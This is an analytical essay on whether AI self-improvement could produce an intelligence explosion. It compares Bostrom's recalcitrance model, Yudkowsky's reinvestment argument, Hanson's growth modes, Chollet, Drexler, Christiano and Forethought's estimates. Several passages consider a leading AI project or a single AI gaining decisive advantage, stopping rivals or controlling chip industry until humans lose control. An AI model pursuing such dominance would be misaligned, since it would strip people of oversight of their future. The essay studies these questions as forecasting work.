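Before the system contributes anything, the effort is just c and the equation is dI/dt = cI. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of (ln 2)/c. Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months, so c is about 0.0385 per month. The clock starts at I = c, when the system contributes as much effort as everyone else put together. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes a similar "crossover" point, after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. The solution is:

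I(t) = c·e^(ct) / (2 − e^(ct))

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, when e^(ct) equals 4/3. It goes to infinity after 18 months, exactly one of the old doubling times, when e^(ct) equals 2 and the denominator reaches zero. Without the system's own contribution, intelligence would only have doubled in those 18 months, so its contribution causes all the growth beyond that doubling.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. The table compares three possibilities. In all three, recalcitrance starts at the same value and the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence.

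| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I(c + I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = c(c + I) | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = c²(c + I)/I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

All three systems improve themselves. Growth approaches an ordinary exponential with an 18-month doubling time if recalcitrance is constant, and a straight line if recalcitrance rises. The three systems complete their first doubling less than eight months apart, so an observer who measured only that doubling, with some error, might not be able to tell which case applied.

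### An industry's record as one machine's property

Bostrom infers falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom supposes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he says roughly matches Moore's law combined with software advances. He concludes that this "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". The algebra is right, since recalcitrance is effort divided by growth, and if a constant effort c produces growth of cI, that is c/cI, or 1/I.

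But the 18-month figure describes an industry, and no individual computer in it doubled its own capacity. Bostrom uses the figure in his equation as if it measured how easily one system could improve itself. The figure for c has the same problem, because the historical effort came from every firm that worked on chips and software. For the system to match that effort at the crossover, a single project would have to contribute as much as a large part of the world's computer industry.

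A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly objects that the chapter's argument is too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies. The commenter argues that many projects attract more effort as people become interested in them, but don't usually grow large enough to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. The commenter wanted an estimate of how far optimization power would grow and where the crossover lies.

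Thorstad objects that effort in chip research was not constant but rose eighteenfold. Bostrom's argument does contain this error, but correcting it only delays the point at which the model goes to infinity from 18 months to about 23. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit. Every doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so if it takes 14% more effort, as the chip record implies, the effort per unit still falls by 43%. Recalcitrance then declines as roughly I to the power −0.8 instead of −1.

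Thorstad's case therefore depends mostly on his other objection, that intelligence is not the same as hardware capacity. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad argues that few people would accept this, and that anyone who does has to explain what they mean by "intelligent". He adds that, in chess and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance.

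Suppose that each doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence. The effort per doubling has been rising by about 14%, so each unit takes about 14% more effort than the last. Recalcitrance then rises exponentially with intelligence, while the system's own contribution rises only in proportion to it. Growth eventually slows because the effort required rises faster than the effort available. On this reading, Thorstad is right that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth in intelligence.

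The reading assumes that a system's research output depends on its intelligence, not on how much hardware it runs on. That is doubtful for software, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same program. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against a claim that one machine becomes more intelligent than against a claim that machines do more research.

### Why recalcitrance might be low anyway

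Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance do concern the AI system itself. If the first human-level AI is an emulation of a brain, its builders could simplify the emulation to make it run faster. An AI could also read far more than any human (Bostrom's example is the Library of Congress), and its owners could buy more hardware for it. Thorstad considers all of this plausible but insufficient, because emulations would soon run into diminishing returns, as Bostrom concedes, and humanity already has access to the Library of Congress without having become superintelligent.

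The reading group's commenters objected more specifically that developers would use such resources on the way to human-level AI. One of them asked why a system able to read very fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was less intelligent. The history of large language models supports this view, since developers trained them on huge collections of internet text long before the models could do research. Another commenter suggested that a less intelligent system might be unable to use the resources at all, in which case they would become available suddenly. But, as the same commenter saw, the sudden change in ability would then need an explanation.

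Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might be the last missing piece, or that a system might suddenly improve once general reasoning became its main way of solving problems. Either would produce a rapid jump in a single system, without any contribution from the chip industry. Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely. The commenters add that the argument about a single insight would apply equally well to any difficult project, and large projects do not usually succeed all at once because of one discovery.

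### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Yudkowsky also once relied on a hardware trend, when he gave a version of Solomonoff's argument about AIs that run on ever faster computers in a 1996 essay. Chalmers quotes the essay but notes that Yudkowsky later marked it obsolete and no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

He replaced it in a series of blog posts in 2008, some of them written in a debate with Robin Hanson, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The later argument focuses on returns on cognitive reinvestment, which Good's argument leaves unspecified. Suppose a program finds improvements worth 10 units, and each unit of improvement lets it find k further units. The total gain is 20 units if k is 0.5, 100 if k is 0.9, 1,000 if k is 0.99, and unlimited if k is 1 or more.

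Many self-improving loops have a very low k. An optimizing compiler, for example, rewrites programs so that they run faster. It can speed itself up by processing its own code, but the faster compiler makes the same changes as the old one, so a second round adds nothing. An AI needs improvements that help it discover further improvements it would otherwise have missed.

Yudkowsky expected a closed loop to either fizzle out quickly or grow explosively. Steady growth at a pace familiar to humans would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely. His argument depends on k staying fairly stable. If k starts above 1 and gradually declines as the system uses up its best ideas, growth can be rapid at first and then slow smoothly.

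His main evidence that returns need not diminish steeply is human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the gap in what the two species can do is much larger. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Roughly constant effort kept producing substantial gains, so recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, did not rise sharply.

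This evidence has an advantage over transistor counts because it concerns intelligence. Its main weakness is that no one knows how strong the selection for intelligence was. One commenter in the reading group argued that evolution's search became less powerful as animals became more complex, because their populations were smaller and their generations longer, yet intelligence probably rose faster. Another replied that selection for intelligence might have changed too. If intelligence became more useful to our ancestors over time, selection for it would have grown stronger, and progress could have stayed steady even as recalcitrance rose.

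Human evolution also isn't an example of reinvestment. More intelligent hominids did not redesign their own brains, so each improvement came from the same blind process of selection as the one before. The evolutionary record therefore gives no direct evidence about the ability to design minds, which the proportionality thesis depends on. The record makes a sharp rise in difficulty just below the human level less likely, but because it ends at human intelligence, it is much weaker evidence about the difficulty of going further.

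### Researchers running on their own chips

Yudkowsky's most direct argument against relying on aggregate history is a thought experiment about Moore's law. Human engineers designed each generation of chips, and their brains ran at the same speed in 2000 as in 1970. He asks how chip progress would have gone if the researchers had been running on the chips. At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes about 31 seconds. It would be strange to expect such researchers to need 18 months of calendar time for their next chip just because humans had.

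The same reasoning applies to the rest of technological history. Agriculture, writing, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could improve the equivalent parts of itself. Yudkowsky therefore expects its growth to be sharply faster than human growth, which has lacked this feedback loop.

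This seems partly right, because data from a period when researchers' speed was constant can't show the effect of making them faster. But the number of researchers and their budgets kept growing during that period, and in a closed loop they would not. Whether progress would be faster overall depends on whether the gain from faster or better researchers outweighs the loss of that growth, so the historical rate is not necessarily a lower limit for the closed loop.

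The work also includes steps that faster thinking does not shorten. Thorstad stresses these bottlenecks, using an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit but the last tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For hardware, the slow part includes mining materials, building factories and supplying electricity.

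An example shows how much this matters for the thought experiment. Suppose that each generation of chips doubles the researchers' speed and takes 18 months, with 12 for thinking and 6 for manufacturing and testing. If the researchers are human, ten generations take 15 years. If they run on their own chips and every step speeds up, the generations take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and all ten take just under 3 years. If only the thinking speeds up, the generations take 18, 12, 9, 7.5 months and so on, approaching 6 months each.

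| What speeds up | Time for ten generations | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 years | A doubling every 18 months |
| Thinking only | 7 years | A doubling every 6 months |
| Everything | Just under 3 years | Doublings shorten towards zero |

The middle case supports Yudkowsky's claim that a trend set by human engineers would be a poor forecast, since progress ends up three times as fast as before. But progress is exponential again in the long run, because manufacturing time sets a minimum length for each generation. Yudkowsky could reply that fast-thinking researchers would look for a faster way to manufacture chips, and they might find one. The thought experiment alone can't show how much of the six months of manufacturing time they could remove.

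### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, so it should have a low probability until its advocates produce strong evidence. He does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about his paper, questions whether the claim is so extraordinary, because they regard a continuation of Roodman's hyperbola as an ordinary prediction. The commenter concedes that this continuation would not by itself imply an explosion in intelligence. Recent growth has also fallen behind Roodman's curve.

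In the same discussion, another participant asked why the hypothesis requires sustained growth, when a few days of explosive growth might be enough. A defender of the paper replied that world population rose impressively between 1800 and 2000 without bringing the complete break with the past that the word "singularity" implies. The participant answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. By that standard, a short burst of growth that took AI just above human level might matter a great deal.

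This weakens Thorstad's case against a dangerous AI more than his case against an explosion. The explosion he disputes would produce machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a short burst would do that only if it were extremely fast. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a paper on the philosophers' criticisms, takes a similar middle position. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes important for safety.

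The commenter who cited Roodman also criticises a statement on Thorstad's blog that progress must slow if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. That does not follow, as the Gentle history showed, because research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. The commenter notes that the published paper avoids this mistake. The paper correctly makes the weaker claim that a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles, but it still leaves out how much additional research the improved systems do over those cycles.

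The same commenter's strongest reply is that the argument doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent. AI research might reduce the computing power needed to run the equivalent of one human researcher. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 AI researchers, and they find a way to halve the computing power each of them needs. The laboratory can then run 2,000 on the same chips. The researchers are no more intelligent, but together they might do twice as much research. If the next halving requires less than twice as much work as the last, it takes less time.

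Under these conditions, research could accelerate even if Thorstad is right that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

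One limit of this reply is that researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's results. If doubling their number raises output by only 50%, progress slows unless each halving of the computing cost takes less than 1.5 times as much work as the last. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough for every kind of intellectual task. For example, a system that judges research ideas poorly could still choose poor ones even if a million copies of it were running. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off in subjects where it can't check them.

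Chalmers and Bostrom describe increasingly intelligent machines, but in the labour argument the machines may stay at about human level while their number and combined output rise. The feedback runs through a laboratory that assigns the work, tests the results and divides a fixed supply of chips among thousands of copies. This answers Thorstad's objection about intelligence, but it makes the single system much less important.

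## The case that improvement is collective

Some critics of the intelligence explosion believe that sustained improvement happens only in groups. A laboratory's AI researchers would depend on chipmakers, customers and other laboratories just as human researchers do, so a growth curve for the whole group would not show how fast one machine could improve by itself. Robin Hanson argues this from economic history, François Chollet from the nature of intelligence, and Eric Drexler from the way engineers build software. The view is compatible with very fast growth, which Hanson expects.

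### Hanson's growth modes

Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead fitted a series of exponentials to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. He found that three "growth modes" were enough to describe the data.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Start of dominance |
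|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The formula's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

In Hanson's interpretation, many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, then slow down as its size limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that the whole economy begins to grow at the faster rate. That activity may exist on a small scale long before then. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that modern growth comes from networks of specialists who share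 what they know.

If the next growth mode is faster than industry by the same factor as one of the earlier changes, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The estimate rests on three past changes, and in the first of them the earlier "mode" is the growth of animal brains, which is not economic output. Hanson has given other figures elsewhere. Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper, gives a doubling time in days. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a month or less, with a change of mode that takes under five years. A more recent statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, gives a doubling time of a few months or less, at some point in the next few centuries. Even a monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year.

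The dates in the table allow a check on the model. Hanson's formula makes the change from farming to industry so gradual that the two modes contribute equally in 2020. The growth rate at that point is the average of their two rates, or 5.7% a year, which would double output in about 12.5 years. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's model has therefore overestimated recent growth, as Roodman's did, although the two models have very different shapes. This weakens Hanson's estimate for the next mode, which he calculates from the 6.3-year figure.

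### The debate over UberTool

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the tools to itself, improves them in secret and asks investors for money on the promise of enormous growth. Hanson asked whether anyone should believe that promise.

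His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. The inventions were excellent, but the team did not get far ahead of everyone else, and most of the benefits went to others who adopted its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the mouse, like writing and science, did not change the human brain.

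Hanson's main objection is that the rest of the world is much larger than any one team. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, he describes a scenario in which a small team finds a set of related innovations that make its AI better than everyone else combined at either innovation or theft, and the AI's resources then outgrow the world economy. But everyone else is also trying to innovate, with help from other AIs. A team with a thousandth of the world's research workers would have to be about a thousand times as productive per worker to match the others.

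Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, says the scenario requires an unusually large single advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a project that keeps a powerful technology secret for a long time. He considers each of these rare. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. A commenter objected that the first two go together, since the ability to self-improve would itself produce a sudden large advance. This objection does not affect the secrecy condition, so if the first two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 1%.

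Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution in which different people invent and improve many technologies over decades. This summary describes how the improvements accumulate better than it describes their speed, given the short doubling times Hanson expects once the new growth mode arrives.

### Chollet on science and its environment

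François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that a brain, human or artificial, can't become more and more intelligent independently of its surroundings. He says human intelligence needs a body, an upbringing, a language and a stock of tools. A clever person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges, and could achieve little by modern standards. People with exceptionally high IQs today don't have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances.

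Chollet concludes that civilisation, rather than any individual, will create superhuman AI, through the work of countless people and the books, computers and mathematics they share. In his view, such an AI would be no more able than any one person to build something greater than itself. It would contribute to the collective effort, as other tools have.

In the essay, Chollet also argues empirically that self-improving loops are common and do not explode. Robots help to make better robots, and investors use their profits to make larger investments, but in each case another part of the system becomes a bottleneck. He considers science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and he sees only linear progress there. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period. In the interview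 *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but repeats that improving one part moves the bottleneck to another.

The claim of linear progress depends on how one counts progress. Hanson's paper cites figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in which the number of "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers doubled every 10. At those rates, discoveries would grow 32-fold in a century while engineers grew about 1,000-fold. The two counts cover different populations and end in the early 1960s. They support Chollet's view that returns to effort diminish, but the number of discoveries still grows exponentially.

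Linear progress would not rule out an explosion either. As with the Steep and Gentle histories, the outcome depends on whether each advance adds research capacity faster than the next advance becomes harder. Chollet's evidence covers only the rising difficulty, because scientific discoveries have not so far multiplied scientists the way better AI could multiply AI researchers.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

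In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argues that many of Chollet's points would prove too much. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and the most intelligent chimpanzees do not build rockets. An observer who used the variation among chimpanzees to set a limit on intelligence would have ruled out humans. The variation among humans is an equally poor guide to the limits of AI, since all human brains are about the same size, run at the same speed and share the same basic design.

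Yudkowsky cites Go against the claim that only a civilisation can build AI. Human players built up their knowledge over centuries, through teachers, records of games and competition. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind, started from the rules and became far stronger than any human after playing against itself for three days. He also cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Large groups of humans combine their thinking inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. An AI would have much faster access to its own tools and memory.

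These examples show that one system can surpass what a civilisation has achieved, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, so AlphaGo Zero could test millions of ideas without waiting for results from the outside world. DeepMind's researchers, not AlphaGo Zero, designed its learning method and built its successor. The chess match was a single game, and a group that chooses its moves by majority vote may not be a good model of a research community.

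Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear. He blames human institutions and human learning, since every new scientist has to spend years acquiring what earlier scientists knew, while an AI could copy that knowledge instantly. Unlike Chollet, he thinks human brains are a bottleneck in AI research. If researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers did not speed up, he would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times faster, because they would choose smaller and quicker experiments. The 50 is an untested guess, but Chollet's position requires a figure close to 1.

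### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes how AI could improve rapidly without any system that improves itself. He treats AI development as a set of separate tasks, such as proposing architectures, gathering data, training and testing models, and writing the supporting software. Developers can automate each task with a system built for that purpose, which Drexler calls a service. As each service improves, it speeds up the development of the others.

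The process as a whole is then recursive, even if no single part of it is. Suppose one service finds better training methods and another designs chips. The first helps train a better chip designer, and the better chips let the first run more experiments. Neither service rewrites its own code or has any goal beyond its task. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be one possible product of such an industry, but Drexler argues that nobody would need it to make this progress.

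In Drexler's picture, research can accelerate without a single agent directing it, though arguments for an explosion often combine the two ideas. Control would not necessarily be widely shared, because one company could own every important service. A company with the best tools for each stage of AI development might pull ahead of its rivals in the same way UberTool promised to, without owning any single AI that could be called self-improving.

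### Christiano's middle position

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that AI will cause extremely rapid growth and disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about what comes before it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, rather than a breakthrough within a small group. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to make money and do research.

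AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, quotes Christiano's test for what he calls slow takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and over eight years before it first doubles within two. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, about five times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would involve much faster growth than any in economic history. Bostrom uses "slow" for a transition that takes decades or centuries.

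In human evolution, a modest change in brains produced a huge change in what a species could do, which looks like a counterexample. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so small changes could bring large gains in an ability that had never been under much selection pressure. AI developers are already trying hard to make systems useful for research and engineering, so gains that large are unlikely to remain available. A sudden jump might therefore be less likely in AI, though this assumes that developers can recognise which abilities matter and know how to improve them.

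Christiano had remarked that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this is true only relative to when superintelligence arrives. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect large effects to begin later than Yudkowsky does.

World output is also an imperfect measure for this dispute. Laws, construction times and slow adoption could hold down output while AI systems became very capable inside a few laboratories. A project might then gain a decisive advantage before output had doubled in four years. That would count against Christiano's prediction, but the statistics would not give the early warning he expects.

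### Do improvements stay where they are made?

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all accept that better AI could speed up research. Much of their disagreement about a single dominant system is about whether an improvement stays with the project that made it. Suppose ten equally good laboratories each discover one 5% improvement a year. If they share everything, every laboratory improves by 63% a year instead of 5%.

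Suppose one of them keeps its discovery secret but can still use the other nine. It improves by 63% while the others improve by 55%, so it gains about 5% on them each year. If the others respond by shutting it out, it improves by only 5% a year and quickly falls behind. To keep pace alone, it would have to make nine discoveries a year, as many as all its rivals together. A leader therefore does best if it can learn from the others and buy what it needs from them without sharing its own discoveries.

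In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks why the most advanced country has not left all the others far behind if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answers that ideas cross borders. China, for example, could grow faster than richer countries because it could import knowledge that others had already produced. Human ancestors, by contrast, pulled steadily away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread into the chimpanzee population. The growth of nations supports Hanson's view, while human evolution supports Yudkowsky's. AI could resemble either, because software is easier to copy than almost anything else but its owners can also keep it secret.

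Recent AI development has looked more like the growth of nations. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and took first place from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.1 scored 151. OpenAI had led since at least August, when it released GPT-5. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models on the index by about three months on average.

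A short lag on an index does not by itself show that improvements spread. Rival laboratories might make the same discoveries independently, because they read the same earlier research and buy similar chips. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, in which case the lag in research ability could be longer than the lag in scores.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, is more direct evidence of copying. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without R1's answers, so at this size, learning from a better model worked much better than trial and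 error.

Developers can also copy a competitor's model, as DeepSeek did with its own. In February 2026, the American laboratory Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they don't measure how much the copied answers improved the other companies' models.

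### Why the past lag may not last

These figures come from a period when people still directed AI research. Employees could move between companies and take ideas with them, and a laboratory with a slightly worse model still had researchers about as good as the leader's. A better model brought in more revenue but did not do most of the work of developing its successor. If AI takes over that work, the leader will have better researchers as well as a better product.

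The leader might also stop releasing its best models. Competitors could not then distill them, because distillation requires access to a model's answers. Distillation also copies what a model can do but not the method that produced it. A follower that relies on distillation can catch up with each new release, but it needs its own research to get ahead.

A lag that stays at three months could still matter far more if progress speeds up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and suggests that growth up to a hundred times as fast might be possible in theory. The table shows the advantage a three-month lead gives at each speed.

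| Speed of progress | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Recent rate, tenfold a year | 1.8 times |
| Ten times as fast | about 320 times |
| A hundred times as fast | as large as physical limits allow |

If a follower stays a fixed time behind, the leader's proportional advantage stays constant under steady exponential growth but widens under hyperbolic growth. For p = 2 and a lag of exactly one month, the leader is 8% ahead a year before its curve would reach infinity, twice as capable as the follower with one month left, and about 11 times as capable with three days left. The present record of close competition is compatible with hyperbolic growth because the large gap appears only near the end.

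A limit to software progress would close the gap again. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before it approached physical limits. The leader would have a huge advantage from when it reached the limit until the follower did, three months later. To remain dominant, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower or gain control of something the follower could not copy, such as most of the world's chip factories.

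The lag could shrink or grow. Followers would also have AI researchers, which might be very good at inferring a competitor's methods from its published results, but a leader could use its AI to improve security and find leaks. The data from 2025 and 2026 cannot show which effect would be larger.

### What follows for a single dominant AI

Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the economy the feedback loop includes. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own algorithms, data and training methods. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also does the research that produces better chips. A full-stack explosion adds robots that build and run the chip factories. Forethought gives rough probabilities that progress would accelerate once AI does all the work in each loop, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

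| Type of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance of acceleration | Likely distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | Possibly one country or company |
| AI-technology | Many months, to print new chips | about 75% | The United States and its allies in the chip industry |
| Full-stack | Years, to build new factories | about 90% | Many countries and companies |

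By these estimates, acceleration is most likely in a full-stack explosion, which is also the hardest kind for one project to control. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms can carry it out alone. A full-stack explosion also needs mines, power stations and factories, so a single AI would have to acquire or control much of the world's industry to keep the gains for itself. Countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, might play a larger part in a full-stack explosion.

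The types can also follow one another. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and slower explosions in chip technology and production come later. The first stage could give one company a temporary lead. Whether it lasted would depend on how much the company could do with it before competitors caught up and the slower industrial stages began. In the gradual scenario, software improvements never accelerate by themselves, but industry as a whole eventually grows extremely fast.

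Acceleration alone therefore does not establish that one AI will dominate. The leading project must also be able to keep its improvements to itself, turn its lead in time into a large lead in ability before progress reaches a limit, and use that ability to overcome everyone else combined. Evidence that discoveries spread quickly casts doubt on the first condition but hardly weakens the argument for very rapid change. It might even strengthen that argument, since laboratories improve faster when they share their discoveries.

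The distinction also matters for arguments about danger. Thorstad describes the singularity as a discontinuity in history, after which the fate of humanity depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. In the classic argument, very fast growth in one system's intelligence explains the break. If growth is slower or many systems share it, that explanation no longer applies. Anyone who still expects the break needs another reason, such as competition between companies leading them to hand more and more decisions to AI.

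This other argument faces different objections. People would have more chances to notice and correct failures, and AI systems from competing developers might check one another. But every important developer would have to keep its systems under control, whereas in the classic scenario only the first project matters. There might also be little time. In the model Alexander describes in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Davidson's model has no sudden jump, but the whole transition still takes no more than about four years.

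## Estimating the feedback loop from field-wide data

Some economists who study innovation, and AI researchers who borrow their methods, hold a fourth view: field-wide growth curves can be evidence about a self-improving AI if there is also a record of the research effort behind them. They accept that the data describe whole fields in which people did the research, but argue that the data still show how fast improvements become harder to find, and that the difficulty will be much the same when AI does the searching.

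### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995 to describe the technology of a whole economy. For AI software it reads:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with half the computing power, A doubles. L is research labour, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency rises. (The full equation also has a constant for the productivity of each researcher, which makes no difference here.)

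The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β accounts for the exhaustion of easy ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. Each time efficiency doubles, a fixed team's growth rate halves if β is 1, but falls by only 13% if β is 0.2.

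Suppose first that people do the research and efficiency grows steadily. The growth rate can stay constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which gives:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

So researchers can estimate r from two growth rates, without estimating λ and β separately. If efficiency grows by 40% a year while research labour grows by 20%, r is 2.

Now let AI supply the labour. If C is a fixed stock of computing power, then L = C × A, because each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does, gives:

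dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or in other words when r is above 1. (The Steep history has an r of about 0.6 and the Gentle one about 1.7.)

r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast it accelerates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is also 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the last.

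The assumption that L = C × A is strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a chain of elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another). Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes an AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.4%. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and growth accelerates only if this product exceeds β. A single low elasticity can therefore prevent acceleration, even if ideas are fairly easy to find.

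### Eighteen times the effort

The best-known application of the method is to computer chips, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). According to the 2017 working-paper version, the economists measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure gives the eighteenfold rise in effort between 1971 and 2014, about 6.8% a year. Transistor density doubled every two years, which is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

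Sceptics of an intelligence explosion can use these figures to ask what would have happened without the extra researchers, while proponents can use them to ask what would have happened if better chips had supplied that extra labour. The table gives the equation's results for both cases, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Research effort after 1971 | Rise in transistor density by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Rises 18-fold, as in the record | about 3 million times |
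| Stays at the 1971 level | about 1,000 times |
| Rises in proportion to transistor density | infinite after 3.6 years |

The second row supports the sceptics and the third supports the proponents.

The third row doesn't describe any real industry, however, because denser chips did not turn into more researchers. The spending data can't even show how much the improved chips contributed to the research, because they don't separate the effect of better computers from the effects of additional staff and larger budgets.

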